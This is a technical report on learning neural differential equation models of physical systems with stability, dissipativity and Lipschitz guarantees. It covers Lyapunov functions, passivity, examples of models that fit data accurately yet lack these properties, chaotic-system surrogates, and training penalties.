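# Stability, dissipativity and Lipschitz guarantees for neural differential equation models learned from data

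## Neural differential equations and the properties that control design needs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, models a system that changes over time by using a neural network to compute the rate of change. An engineer who has recordings of a machine but no trustworthy equations for it can fit such a model to the recordings and use it to predict how the machine will respond to new inputs. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for learning models suited to control, lists robotics, power systems and structural identification among the applications.

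Control design needs a model to have certain properties as well as predict accurately. A machine with friction loses energy, comes to rest when nothing drives it, and typically moves only a little when pushed a little. Control theory defines such properties precisely, and many controller design methods start from them. The architecture of a plain neural network guarantees none of them, even when the machine has them all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn a model from data while proving that it has the desired property.

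### Training a neural ODE

The model consists of two functions with adjustable weights θ:

dx/dt = f(x, u; θ),  y = h(x, u; θ)

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system evolves (for a swinging arm, its angle and angular velocity). The input u might be a motor torque, and the output y is what the sensors measure. The function f is the vector field, which assigns a velocity to every state, and a trajectory is a curve that follows those velocities.

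The idea in its present form comes from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They started from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. That is the same arithmetic as Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation numerically:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt f(x(t), u(t))

As the network gains layers and the corrections get smaller, it approaches a differential equation. In image classification, one of the first uses, "time" in this equation just represents the network's depth. In a model of a machine, it is physical time, and the solver's output is a prediction that one can compare with recorded data. More accurate solvers evaluate f several times per step, and adaptive solvers vary the step size to keep the estimated error near a tolerance.

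During training, the solver starts from the initial state of a recorded run and receives the recorded input. The trajectory loss is the sum of |ŷ(t) − y(t)|² over all measurement times and runs, where ŷ is the computed output and y is the measured output. If the sensors do not measure the full initial state, the modeller must estimate it or fix it by convention.

To reduce the loss by gradient descent, one needs its derivative with respect to θ. Backpropagation through the solver treats every solver step as a layer and applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. This gives the derivative of the number the computer actually calculated, but the computer must store the intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues preferred the continuous adjoint method, which finds the gradient from a second differential equation. Let a(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the state x(t). Then,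 for the weights of f,

da/dt = −(∂f/∂x)' a,  d(loss)/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ (∂f/∂θ)' a dt

where the prime denotes the transpose. The solver runs the equation for a(t) backwards from the end of the run, and at each measurement time a(t) jumps by the derivative of that measurement's error. If the solver also recomputes x(t) backwards along the way, memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

Chen and colleagues listed additional numerical error as a drawback of backpropagating through the solver, but Kidger's thesis, *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), considers the resulting gradients the gold standard because they belong to the discretised model that training fits to the data. The adjoint method's weakness is that it recomputes the state backwards in time, which matters most for strongly stable systems. For dx/dt = −5x, errors shrink forwards in time but grow when the equation is solved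 backwards. Over four seconds they grow by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, so an error of one billionth at the end becomes almost one half at the start. Storing the state at selected times and interpolating between them avoids the problem for a modest amount of memory, and Kidger adds that the plain adjoint method often works anyway. In general the two gradients agree only if the solver handles both the state and adjoint equations accurately, a condition that *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020) states for Euler steps. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, extend the point to physics simulators in general, arguing that a gradient can be exact only relative to a stated object, which may be the computation that ran, the equation it approximates, or the continuous dynamics behind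 both. Guarantees need the same care, because a proof about f applies to the differential equation, while the predictions come from a solver.

Both procedures use only the values and derivatives of f, so a designer can replace the plain network with any differentiable formula that contains networks and train it in the same way.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

If the input is zero, or a fixed feedback law computes it from the state, the model reduces to dx/dt = F(x). An equilibrium is a state at which F is zero; a shift of coordinates puts it at x = 0. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as desired whenever they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start nearby converge to it. It is exponentially stable if they converge at a guaranteed rate, |x(t)| ≤ M e^(−λt) |x(0)| for some positive constants M and λ. The region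 of attraction is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. It need not be the whole state space. For example, a damped pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there and never reaches the hanging equilibrium.

Checking these definitions directly would mean solving the equation from every starting state. Lyapunov's method needs only an inequality on F. Suppose that a smooth function V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a region D around it, and that

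dV/dt = ∇V(x)' F(x) ≤ 0 for all x in D

where ∇V is the gradient of V. Then the origin is stable, and if the inequality is strict away from the origin, it is asymptotically stable. The reason is that V cannot fall below zero, yet outside any small neighbourhood of the origin it falls at a rate bounded away from zero, so the trajectory must eventually enter that neighbourhood.

Under the strict inequality, any bounded set {V(x) ≤ c} that fits inside D lies in the region of attraction, because V would have to rise for a trajectory to leave the set. Trajectories that start elsewhere in D may not converge, since they can leave D while V is still falling. For the guarantee to cover the whole state space, the inequality must hold everywhere and V must grow without limit as |x| does.

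A convenient condition for exponential stability is dV/dt ≤ −αV with α > 0, which implies V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0)). If V also lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|² for positive constants c₁ and c₂, the state decays exponentially at the rate α/2.

A mass on a spring with a damper shows how these conditions work. Let q be the position, v the velocity, m the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and b the damping coefficient, and let an external force u push the mass. The state is x = (q, v), and Newton's law gives

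dq/dt = v,  m dv/dt = u − kq − bv

The stored energy is V = (kq² + mv²)/2. Differentiating it along a trajectory gives

dV/dt = kqv + v(u − kq − bv) = uv − bv²

The spring terms cancel because the spring only exchanges energy with the moving mass. With no external force, dV/dt = −bv², so the origin is stable. The strict inequality fails at the turning points of the swing, where v is zero but the mass is not in equilibrium. By LaSalle's invariance principle, trajectories in a bounded set they cannot leave still approach the largest set of complete trajectories along which dV/dt stays zero. Here v can stay zero only if the spring force is also zero, which happens only at the origin, so the trajectories converge there.

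The physical energy also fails the condition dV/dt ≤ −αV, for the same reason, even though the system is exponentially stable. *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics* (Okamoto and Kojima, 2024) uses this system as a benchmark with m = k = b = 1. For these values, the function W = (q² + qv + v²)/2 satisfies dW/dt = −W, which yields |x(t)| ≤ √3 e^(−t/2) |x(0)|. A system may therefore be exponentially stable even when the most natural candidate for V does not prove it, which is one reason to learn V from data instead of prescribing it.

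### Dissipativity, passivity and gain

Lyapunov functions describe a system left to itself. For a system with inputs and outputs, the corresponding notion is dissipativity. A system is dissipative with respect to a supply rate w(u, y) if there is a non-negative storage function V such that

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ w(u(t), y(t)) dt

for every initial state, every input and every T. The left side is the change in stored energy and the right side the energy supplied, though neither has to be energy in the physical sense. For a differentiable V the condition is the same as dV/dt ≤ w(u, y) at every state and every input. Okamoto and Kojima allow V to vanish away from the origin, while Sivaranjani and colleagues require it to be positive there. The stricter version matters for stability: if w is never positive when u = 0, a positive V becomes a Lyapunov function for the undriven system.

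For the mass, spring and damper, let the output be the velocity, y = v. The energy balance then reads

dV/dt = uy − by²

The force delivers power uy, and the damper loses power by². Dropping the loss term gives dV/dt ≤ uy, which is passivity, meaning the system cannot give out more energy than it has received and stored.

Most supply rates in use are quadratic, w = y'Qy + 2y'Su + u'Ru, and the matrices Q, S and R determine the property. The table gives Sivaranjani and colleagues' choices for passivity, strict passivity and gain, together with the intermediate case that fits the example. In the table, I is the identity matrix, and ε, δ and γ are positive numbers.

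| Property | Q | S | R | Supply rate | Mass, spring and damper with y = v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity | 0 | ½I | 0 | u'y | holds |
| Output-strict passivity | −εI | ½I | 0 | u'y − ε y'y | holds for ε up to b |
| Strict passivity | −εI | ½I | −δI | u'y − ε y'y − δ u'u | fails for every δ |
| L2 gain at most γ | −(1/γ)I | 0 | γI | γ u'u − (1/γ) y'y | holds for γ of at least 1/b |

The system is not strictly passive. Under a constant nonzero force, the mass eventually comes to rest against the stretched spring. Its velocity is then zero, so the supply rate equals −δu². The stored energy would have to keep falling at a rate of at least δu², which is impossible for a non-negative function. Imposing this row of the table on a learned model would therefore exclude the true system.

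The last row follows from the energy balance. Since uy is at most u²/(2b) + by²/2, twice the stored energy satisfies d(2V)/dt ≤ u²/b − by². Integrating gives

∫₀ᵀ y² dt ≤ (1/b²) ∫₀ᵀ u² dt + (2/b) V(x(0))

so for a system that starts at rest, the norm of the output (the square root of the integral of y²) is at most 1/b times the norm of the input. The smallest such factor is the L2 gain. Here it is exactly 1/b, which a sinusoidal force at the natural frequency approaches over a long run. Okamoto and Kojima write the same property with Q = −I and R = γ²I, which only rescales the storage function.

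These properties depend on the choice of input and output as well as on the machine. The same mass on a spring is no longer passive if the sensor measures position instead of velocity. When the force oscillates faster than the natural frequency, the displacement mostly has the opposite sign to the force, so the integral of uq over a full cycle is negative while the stored energy returns to its initial value.

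Incremental dissipativity compares two trajectories. It replaces the storage function by V(x₁, x₂) and the supply rate by w(u₁ − u₂, y₁ − y₂), where the subscripts mark two arbitrary runs of the same system. It is useful when a machine has to follow a moving target and spends little time near any equilibrium. Sivaranjani and colleagues note that incremental dissipativity implies ordinary dissipativity, but the reverse holds in general only for linear systems. In the linear example, the difference between two runs obeys the same equation of motion, so the energy of the difference serves as storage. If the spring force gains a cubic term cq³, the system stays passive, with an extra cq⁴/4 in the stored energy, but the energy of the difference no longer works as storage because q₁³ − q₂³ is not a function of q₁ − q₂. Two runs may also fail to converge. With light damping and a strong periodic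 force, such an oscillator can settle into either of two steady motions under the same input, depending on where it started. Contraction, the property that any two trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially, rules this out.

### Lipschitz constants and gain

In the literature on learned dynamics, "sensitivity" or "robustness" can refer to three different quantities. One is the Lipschitz constant L of the vector field f, the largest factor by which f stretches the distance between two states under the same input. A finite L ensures that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state (given, for example, a continuous input).

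Another Lipschitz constant is that of the map from the initial state to the state at a later time T. Kidger states a theorem in *On Neural Differential Equations* that the derivative J(t) of the state at time t with respect to the initial state solves dJ/dt = (∂f/∂x) J, starting from the identity matrix. It follows that the map stretches distances by at most e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f in x. This bound is often very loose, because L measures only the size of ∂f/∂x, not whether it brings trajectories together or drives them apart. For example, dx/dt = −5x and dx/dt = 5x both have L = 5, but in one second the distance between two trajectories shrinks by a factor of about 148 under the first equation and grows by the same factor under the second.

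The input-output gain instead measures how much the whole input history can affect the whole output history. The mass-spring-damper system with m = k = 1 shows how much the three can differ.

| Quantity | Damping b = 1 | Damping b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the vector field in the state | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| Lipschitz constant of the map from x(0) to x(10) | 0.010 | 0.62 |
| L2 gain from force to velocity | 1 | 10 |

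Removing most of the damping lowers the Lipschitz constant of the vector field but raises the gain tenfold. At b = 1, the general bound e^(LT) allows distances to grow by a factor of about ten million over ten seconds, while the true map shrinks every distance to a hundredth or less of its initial value. A small Lipschitz constant for the network inside a neural ODE is therefore not evidence of stability or of a small gain.

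### Three ways to impose a property

Control engineers want the model to have these properties because many design methods assume them. For example, engineers can use a dissipative model to derive a controller together with a proof about the closed loop. If the model lacks the required property, the proof does not apply, even if the plant has that property and the model predicts its behavior well.

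Sivaranjani and colleagues sort the methods for putting a property into a learned model by where it enters the training problem. In its general form, training minimises

loss(θ) + r(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0

over a chosen family of functions f and h. With direct parameterisation, the family itself contains only models that have the property. A hard constraint is a condition g(θ) ≤ 0 that the trained weights must satisfy, such as a linear matrix inequality (a requirement that a symmetric matrix depending linearly on the unknowns be positive or negative semidefinite). A soft constraint is a penalty r(θ) that grows as the model violates the property.

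Suppose m and k are known and only the damping b must be learned from data. Writing b = e^β and training β is direct parameterisation, since every value of β gives positive damping. Requiring b ≥ 0 during the optimisation is a hard constraint. Adding a multiple of max(0, −b) to the loss is a soft constraint. If the data are noisy and the multiplier is small, the trained model may still have negative damping, which creates energy from nothing.

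Each method has drawbacks. Penalties are easy to add but do not guarantee that the model has the desired property. Hard constraints can bias the fit, because the model that best filters noise out of the data may not satisfy them. Direct parameterisation limits the functions that the model can represent and can make training harder. In an example from the survey, two neural network designs with built-in monotonicity, meaning that larger inputs never produce smaller outputs, had about 1.3 and 2.3 times the mean squared error of an unconstrained neural network when predicting voltages in a power network.

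These categories are less distinct for neural networks than for a single damping coefficient. Some methods correct a network's output with a formula so that a chosen or learned V always decreases. Sivaranjani and colleagues call these hard constraints, but they could equally be called direct parameterisations, since every setting of the weights gives a stable model. Their own example of a hard constraint instead requires the integral of violations of Lyapunov's inequality over the state space to be zero. In practice, a finite number of sample points replaces the integral, so violations between those points can go undetected.

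## Why an accurate fit does not secure stability or dissipativity

Engineers usually judge a model by its prediction error on held-out recordings. These recordings cover a limited stretch of time, a few inputs, and the states the plant visited. Stability concerns all future time, and dissipativity also concerns every possible input, so a model can pass the test and still lack either property.

### How fast prediction errors can grow

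Let f be the plant's vector field and f̂ the model's, and suppose that they differ by at most ε at every state on the plant's trajectory. Start both systems from the same state with the same input, and let δ be the distance between the two trajectories. At the plant's current state, the two fields disagree by up to ε. The model is also at a slightly different state, which adds at most Lδ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f̂. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most ε + Lδ, and solving this inequality gives

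δ(T) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) uses this bound to explain why a network that closely reproduces a vector field can still drift far from the true trajectory in a long simulation. For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.032 after one second and about 110 after five. Reducing the five-second bound to 0.032 would require an ε of about 0.000003.

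A simple system can attain this worst-case bound. If the plant is dx/dt = 2x, the model is dx/dt = 2x + 0.01, and both start at x = 0, the error equals the bound at every time. If the plant is instead dx/dt = −2x and the model is dx/dt = −2x + 0.01, ε and L are unchanged, but the error never exceeds 0.005. After a tenth of a second the two errors are 0.0011 and 0.0009, so the two cases are hard to tell apart in a short test, even though the first error grows exponentially and the second stays small.

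A large error also does not prove that a model is bad. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially even between two runs of the plant itself. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) makes this point to justify comparing long-run statistics instead of individual trajectories.

### Stability can disappear at any accuracy

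A model can be unstable where the plant is stable, even if its trajectories stay close to the plant's forever. An example is the plant dx/dt = −x³ with the model dx/dt = εx − x³. On the interval from −1 to 1, the two vector fields differ by at most ε. Every trajectory of the plant converges to the origin, because V = x²/2 satisfies dV/dt = −x⁴. In the model, the term εx dominates near zero and pushes the state away, so for every positive ε the origin is unstable and two new equilibria appear at ±√ε.

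With ε = 0.01, these equilibria lie at ±0.1. Starting from x = 1, the plant reaches 0.218 after ten seconds and the model reaches 0.230. After a thousand seconds, the plant is at 0.022 but the model has settled at 0.1. The plant is vulnerable because its vector field has zero slope at the origin. It therefore converges more slowly than exponentially, and even a tiny error of the wrong sign in that slope reverses the direction of motion near the origin. The failure does not involve exponential error growth, since plant and model trajectories that start at the same point never differ by more than √ε.

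Exponential stability leaves some margin. Suppose that the plant dx/dt = F(x) is exponentially stable at the origin and F is smooth. Its matrix of derivatives there, A, then has only eigenvalues with negative real part, and the equation A'P + PA = −I has a positive definite solution P. Use V = x'Px as a Lyapunov function. Close to the origin F(x) is nearly Ax, so in some ball around it dV/dt ≤ −½|x|² along the plant's trajectories. For a model with vector field F + E, the same V satisfies

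dV/dt ≤ −½|x|² + 2‖P‖ |x| |E(x)|

where ‖P‖ is the largest eigenvalue of P. What follows depends on what one knows about the error E.

If the values are close, so that |E(x)| ≤ ε, the right side is negative only where |x| > 4‖P‖ε. If ε is small compared with the ball's radius, trajectories that start near the origin move into a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to ε, but the bound does not determine how they behave inside it. For example, dx/dt = −x + ε sin(2x/ε) stays within ε of dx/dt = −x everywhere, but its slope at the origin is +1 instead of −1, so the origin repels nearby trajectories and they settle at about ±0.95ε.

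If the derivatives are close too, stability survives. Suppose first that the model has its equilibrium in the right place, so E(0) = 0, and that the matrix of derivatives of E has norm at most ε₁ in the ball. Then |E(x)| ≤ ε₁|x| and

dV/dt ≤ −(½ − 2‖P‖ε₁)|x|²

which makes the origin exponentially stable whenever ε₁ < 1/(4‖P‖). If the model's equilibrium is slightly off, sufficiently small errors in values and derivatives ensure that exactly one equilibrium lies nearby, and the argument works around that point.

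The margin can be small. For the mass, spring and damper with m = k = 1, the plant is linear and the threshold doubles to 1/(2‖P‖), which is 0.28 for damping b = 1 and 0.048 for b = 0.1. Models of lightly damped machines, where stability is most in doubt, therefore need the most accurate derivatives, but the trajectory loss does not measure derivatives directly. The result also applies only in a ball around one equilibrium.

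### A circuit model that gives out energy

Passivity can fail in an even simpler setting, with a linear plant, a linear model and little noise. Sivaranjani and colleagues simulate a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor in series, each with value 1. The input u is the source voltage and the output y is the current. The circuit has the same equations as the mass, spring and damper with b = 1, with current replacing velocity, so it is passive.

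The training input is u(t) = e^(−0.1t) sin(πt), a slowly fading oscillation. The circuit starts with a current of 0.1 and a capacitor voltage of 0.2, and the simulation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005. MATLAB's System Identification Toolbox produces a two-state model with a fit of 95.81%, where 100% is a perfect match. Sivaranjani and colleagues test this model with a linear matrix inequality for passivity and find that no storage function x'Px satisfies it.

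The frequency response shows where the model goes wrong. For a stable linear system, G(jω) is the complex number that gives the amplitude ratio and phase shift between a sinusoidal input of frequency ω and the output it eventually produces. The system is passive exactly when the real part of G(jω) is non-negative at every frequency. A negative real part means that the system delivers power to the source on average. From the matrices in the survey, the transfer functions work out as

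plant: G(s) = s / (s² + s + 1)

model: G(s) = (0.983s − 0.0434) / (s² + 0.954s + 0.950)

At the test frequency of π rad/s, the amplitude ratio is 0.334 for the plant and 0.328 for the model, so the fit is good where the input's energy is concentrated. At zero frequency, the plant's gain is 0 because a capacitor blocks steady current, but the model's gain is −0.046. The real part of the model's frequency response is negative below about 0.2 rad/s, a band that contains only about 0.25% of the input's energy.

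Under a constant voltage of 1, the model therefore settles to a steady current of −0.046. The current flows against the voltage, so the model supplies 0.046 units of energy per second for as long as the voltage stays on. This defect can make a feedback loop unstable, even though the model is stable on its own. If a second capacitor of value 1 replaces the voltage source, the current dies away in the real circuit, but in the model it contains a component that doubles about every 31 seconds. The theorem that two passive systems in negative feedback form a stable loop does not apply, because the capacitor is passive but the model is not.

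To repair the model, Sivaranjani and colleagues keep A, B and D fixed and look for the smallest change in the output matrix C that makes the inequality solvable. The required change is small. It adds (−0.0001, −0.0025) to the original C of (−0.2338, 0.0144) and lowers the fit from 95.81% to 95.23%.

The printed result appears to contain two misprints. Adding the change to C gives a second entry of 0.0119, but the survey prints −0.0119. With the positive sign, the gain at zero frequency is −0.0001, which is zero to the precision of the printed digits. With the negative sign, the model would also be passive, but its gain at zero frequency would be 0.43 and its response at the test frequency would shift by about 14%, which is hard to reconcile with a fit of 95.23%. The printed storage matrix P does not satisfy the inequality with either sign. Changing its lower right entry from 0.0119 to about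 0.0035 makes it satisfy the inequality with the positive sign, up to rounding.

The smallest repair puts the model exactly on the boundary of passivity, where the plant also lies, so even a gain of −0.0001 caused by rounding is formally a violation. For the model to stay passive after rounding, the designer has to require a margin and accept a slightly larger change to the model. Fitting first and repairing afterwards can also be applied to neural networks, as the later discussion of a Duffing oscillator shows.

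The survey has another example, a three-state linear system with an identified model that fits 99.6% and is not passive. As printed, this example does not support the conclusion, because the supposedly passive plant is not passive either. Its transfer function is

G(s) = (s³ + s² + 3s + 6) / (s³ + 2s² + 3s + 4)

and at ω = √3 this equals −1.5. Under a sinusoidal input of that frequency, the output is exactly opposite in sign to the input, so the system gives out energy. Reversing the sign of the first entry of C would make the plant passive, so the cause may be another misprint, but the circuit is the safer example.

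### What a recording leaves undetermined

Testing the circuit model with a constant voltage would have revealed its error. At a constant voltage of 1, the real current falls below 0.01 within ten seconds, while the model's current settles at −0.046, a magnitude about nine times the standard deviation of the noise. When the training input leaves out a band of frequencies, the data do not constrain the model's response in that band, and fitting will set it to whatever reduces the error at other frequencies.

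Better inputs would not fully solve the problem, because the plant is on the boundary of passivity. Its gain at zero frequency is exactly zero, so any estimate from noisy data will be slightly positive or slightly negative. If the estimate is negative, the model cannot be passive, though the difference in prediction error may be far too small to measure. Such plants are common in engineering, since any series capacitor or restoring spring makes the gain at zero frequency zero.

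The length of a recording matters for the same reason. If the model's gain at zero frequency were −0.0001 instead of −0.046, a constant voltage of 1 would extract only 0.01 units of energy in a hundred seconds. The model would still not be passive, because the energy extracted would eventually exceed any finite initial store.

A single matrix inequality can check a linear model at every frequency, but a nonlinear model can also behave differently in regions that the data never reached. Suppose that a plant obeys dx/dt = −x + u and that a network f̂(x), trained on states between −1 and 1, replaces the term −x. If the network has one hidden layer of tanh units, |f̂(x)| never exceeds some bound M. A constant input u greater than M then drives the model's state to infinity, while the plant settles at x = u. This can happen even if the model is almost perfect on the whole training interval. Pendulum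 models in a later section also diverge under long inputs.

### Models of chaotic systems over long runs

Experiments on chaotic systems give the most detailed evidence of what an accurate fit can miss. No model can follow the trajectories of these systems for long, so researchers compare long-run behaviour instead. Because short-horizon accuracy is not sufficient, *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) lists other properties that a learned model should reproduce, including the shape of the attractor (the set that trajectories approach and then stay on), the long-run distribution of states and the rates of chaotic expansion.

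The usual test case is the Lorenz '63 system, a three-variable simplification of atmospheric convection. Its trajectories circle irregularly around the two lobes of a butterfly-shaped attractor. Its three Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small separations grow or shrink, are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The positive exponent means the system is chaotic, and the negative one describes how quickly nearby states approach the attractor.

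Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from one Lorenz trajectory, with a time step of 0.01, and tested them on 8,000 more. One group of models learned only to predict the next state. The other also learned to match the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, which the researchers computed from the true equations. The Wasserstein distance in the table is the average distance the states of one long run would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

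| Network | Training target | Wasserstein distance | Error in the three Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | values | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | values and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.012 |
| Residual | values | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | values and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Fourier layers | values | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier layers | values and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.051 |

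In one comparison, a model trained on values had Lyapunov exponents of 0.87, 0.01 and −4.82. It reproduced the chaotic growth almost correctly, but contracted towards the attractor only a third as strongly as it should have. The model trained on Jacobians had exponents of 0.88, 0.00 and −14.54. The pattern was similar in a much larger system, a discretised Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with 127 states, where the best value-trained model reproduced 2 of the first 64 exponents to within 10% and the best Jacobian-trained model reproduced more than half.

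Matching derivatives also improved the values, which complicates the comparison. In the search over network sizes, the lowest relative error in the values fell from 1.03% to 0.10% for fully connected networks and from 1.31% to 0.69% for residual ones. But better values alone are unlikely to explain the more accurate exponents, because in the residual networks the error in the exponents fell a thousandfold while the error in the values only roughly halved.

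The attraction is probably weak because the training points lie almost entirely on the attractor. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, note that chaotic attractors tend to be very thin in the directions of the negative exponents. The data therefore contain few pairs of states that show how fast a displacement off the attractor shrinks. Adding states off the attractor is not always enough, since Park and colleagues found that value-trained models missed the correct statistics even when the training data included trajectories approaching the attractor.

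Park and colleagues also prove a positive result that resembles the local one for equilibria. They assume that the plant is uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that everywhere on the attractor small separations split into directions that expand and directions that contract, at rates bounded away from zero. If a model stays close to such a plant in both values and derivatives along the model's own trajectory, then some true trajectory stays near, or "shadows", the model's throughout the run. To conclude that the model has the right statistics, we must also assume that the shadowing trajectory is typical of the plant, because chaotic systems have exceptional trajectories whose averages can be quite different.

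Neither assumption is easy to check, and Lorenz '63 is not uniformly hyperbolic. The second assumption can also fail in practice. Park and colleagues tested a "plucked" tent map, a one-dimensional chaotic system known to be prone to atypical shadowing. The map's true Lyapunov exponent is 0.32. The value-trained model had an exponent of 0.58, and the Jacobian-trained model still had 0.50, even though it approximated both the map and its derivative reasonably well.

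True Jacobians are rarely available for a real machine, so it matters whether ordinary trajectory data can replace them. Longer training trajectories help somewhat. When Park and colleagues trained a fully connected model of the Lorenz system on 10-step sequences, its last Lyapunov exponent was −5.5. With 50-step sequences it was −9.9, and the residual network's was −10.8, both still far from the true value of −14.5. Even where the attractor looked right, some starting states led to atypical trajectories.

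A calculation by Janvier and Meunier suggests why longer sequences help only partly. Let E = f̂ − f again be the model's error, and compare two Euler steps of length Δt from the same state. The difference between the model's prediction and the true state is approximately

2Δt E + Δt² (J_E f + Ĵ E)

where J_E and Ĵ are the matrices of derivatives of E and f̂. A one-step prediction involves only E. The second step adds J_E f, the derivative of the error in the direction in which the plant is moving. Training on trajectories therefore constrains some derivatives, but at this order it puts no direct constraint on how the error changes across the direction of motion, which is where the pull towards an attractor acts.

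Janvier and Meunier added the missing terms as extra losses, and one version estimates them from differences between recorded states. They trained on at most five steps and then simulated for five to eight times as long as the training trajectories. Matching J_E f stabilised models of a rotating rigid body and of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Penalising the size of the model's own Jacobian instead gave the worst results on the rigid body, so limiting a model's sensitivity does not replace learning it accurately. Training on longer sequences also helped, but several rigid-body trajectories still diverged after 4,000 steps.

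Training on trajectories alone sometimes works. Ko and colleagues trained models on ten-step sequences from Lorenz '63 and two other chaotic systems, with measurement noise of 1%, 5% or 10%. At 1% noise, models trained only on trajectories learned the attractor and predicted about as well as models trained with additional losses. At 10% noise on Lorenz '63, the trajectory-only model's vector field was still moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but its Jacobians were completely wrong. Ko and colleagues improved the Jacobians without knowing the true ones by comparing how small clouds of neighbouring data points spread and contract under the plant and under the model. A rival method that matches the long-run distribution directly reproduced long-run statistics slightly better but had less accurate Jacobians.

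Averages over many runs can also hide rare failures. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) trained Lorenz models on single steps, using five random seeds per method, and simulated each model from 1,000 states on the attractor. They counted a run as failed if it left the attractor or its leading Lyapunov exponent was off by more than 0.1. Their methods use a simulator that supplies exact derivatives at any chosen state.

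| Training target | Failed runs out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Values | 5,000 |
| Values, including at randomly shifted states | 69 |
| Values and Jacobians | 49 |
| Values, Jacobians and second derivatives | 17 |
| Values and Jacobians, including at randomly shifted states | 0 |

The first row makes value matching look worse than it should, because the value-trained model was also a less accurate fit. In a test of one model per method, its one-step error was 126 times that of the model trained on Jacobians at shifted states. The other rows are more informative, because those models generally reproduce the attractor and fail only occasionally. Kang and colleagues traced one failure in a model from the second row. It moved normally between the two lobes for about 139 time units, then passed close to the unstable equilibrium between them. The plant would have turned towards one of the lobes there,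 but the model continued downwards, left the region covered by the data and ended up in a small attractor that the plant does not have. A test from the same starting state would have missed this defect if it had run for less than about 139 time units. In a separate experiment, the states of a value-trained model reached magnitudes of about a thousand. This report covers methods that prevent such blow-up later.

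Kang and colleagues show mathematically that matching Jacobians at shifted states also penalises errors in the second derivatives, which describe how the Jacobian changes between data points. This cannot fully explain the last row, since models trained directly on second derivatives still failed 17 times. The shifted states also supply information from just outside the attractor, where the traced failure occurred. Zero failures in 5,000 runs is strong evidence for these five models over the simulated time, but it does not prove that no starting state leads to a false attractor.

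Kang and colleagues also found that local accuracy did not guarantee correct long-run behaviour in a 396-dimensional Lorenz '96 system, another simplified model of the atmosphere. They replaced one term of the equations with a network, trained it at one strength of external forcing and then doubled the forcing. The two methods that also constrain second derivatives stayed close to the true behaviour for all 500 time units. The model trained on Jacobians along the unshifted trajectories switched to a false high-amplitude regime after about 80 time units, although its leading Lyapunov exponents were close to the true ones. The model trained on values had positive exponents that were much too large, but it remained on a bounded attractor with occasional bursts.

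## Penalties during training and verification afterwards

When the data do not ensure that a model has a property, the easiest remedy is a soft constraint, or penalty, which works with almost any architecture. A penalty does not guarantee the property, so a separate program can try to prove after training that the model has it.

### Adding a stability condition to the loss

Consider an undriven model dx/dt = f̂(x), with a second network V as its candidate Lyapunov function. Exponential decay of V requires dV/dt ≤ −αV, so the violation at a state x is

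v(x) = max(0, ∇V(x)' f̂(x) + αV(x))

At every training step, the program draws N states from the region of interest and minimises

trajectory loss + (λ/N) Σ v(xᵢ)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient descent adjusts both networks, bending the vector field towards lower values of V and reshaping V to suit the vector field. Because v depends only on the model, the sampled states can lie where the plant never went, and computing the penalty does not require a solver. For dissipativity, the program samples inputs as well and penalises any excess of dV/dt over the supply rate w(u, y).

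V must be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, which its architecture can ensure. Sivaranjani and colleagues give the example V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)|² + a|x|², where φ is a network with tanh units and a is positive. They combine it with the constraint

∫ max(0, dV/dt + γ|x|) dx ≤ 0

The integrand is never negative, so the constraint holds only if dV/dt ≤ −γ|x| throughout the region. This is the survey's hard constraint mentioned earlier, which offers no more certainty than a penalty once a finite sum replaces the integral. The printed margin, γ|x|, is also impossible to meet near the origin. V is smooth and has its minimum at the origin, where f̂ is zero, so dV/dt shrinks in proportion to |x|², faster than γ|x|. A margin of γ|x|² avoids the problem.

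For linear models dx/dt = Ax, the survey describes a penalty that does yield a proof when it reaches zero. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, every eigenvalue of A lies in a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries Aᵢᵢ, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The penalty

r = Σᵢ max(0, Aᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} |Aᵢⱼ| + ε)

is zero only if all the discs lie to the left of −ε, which makes the model stable. It has one term per state and needs no samples.

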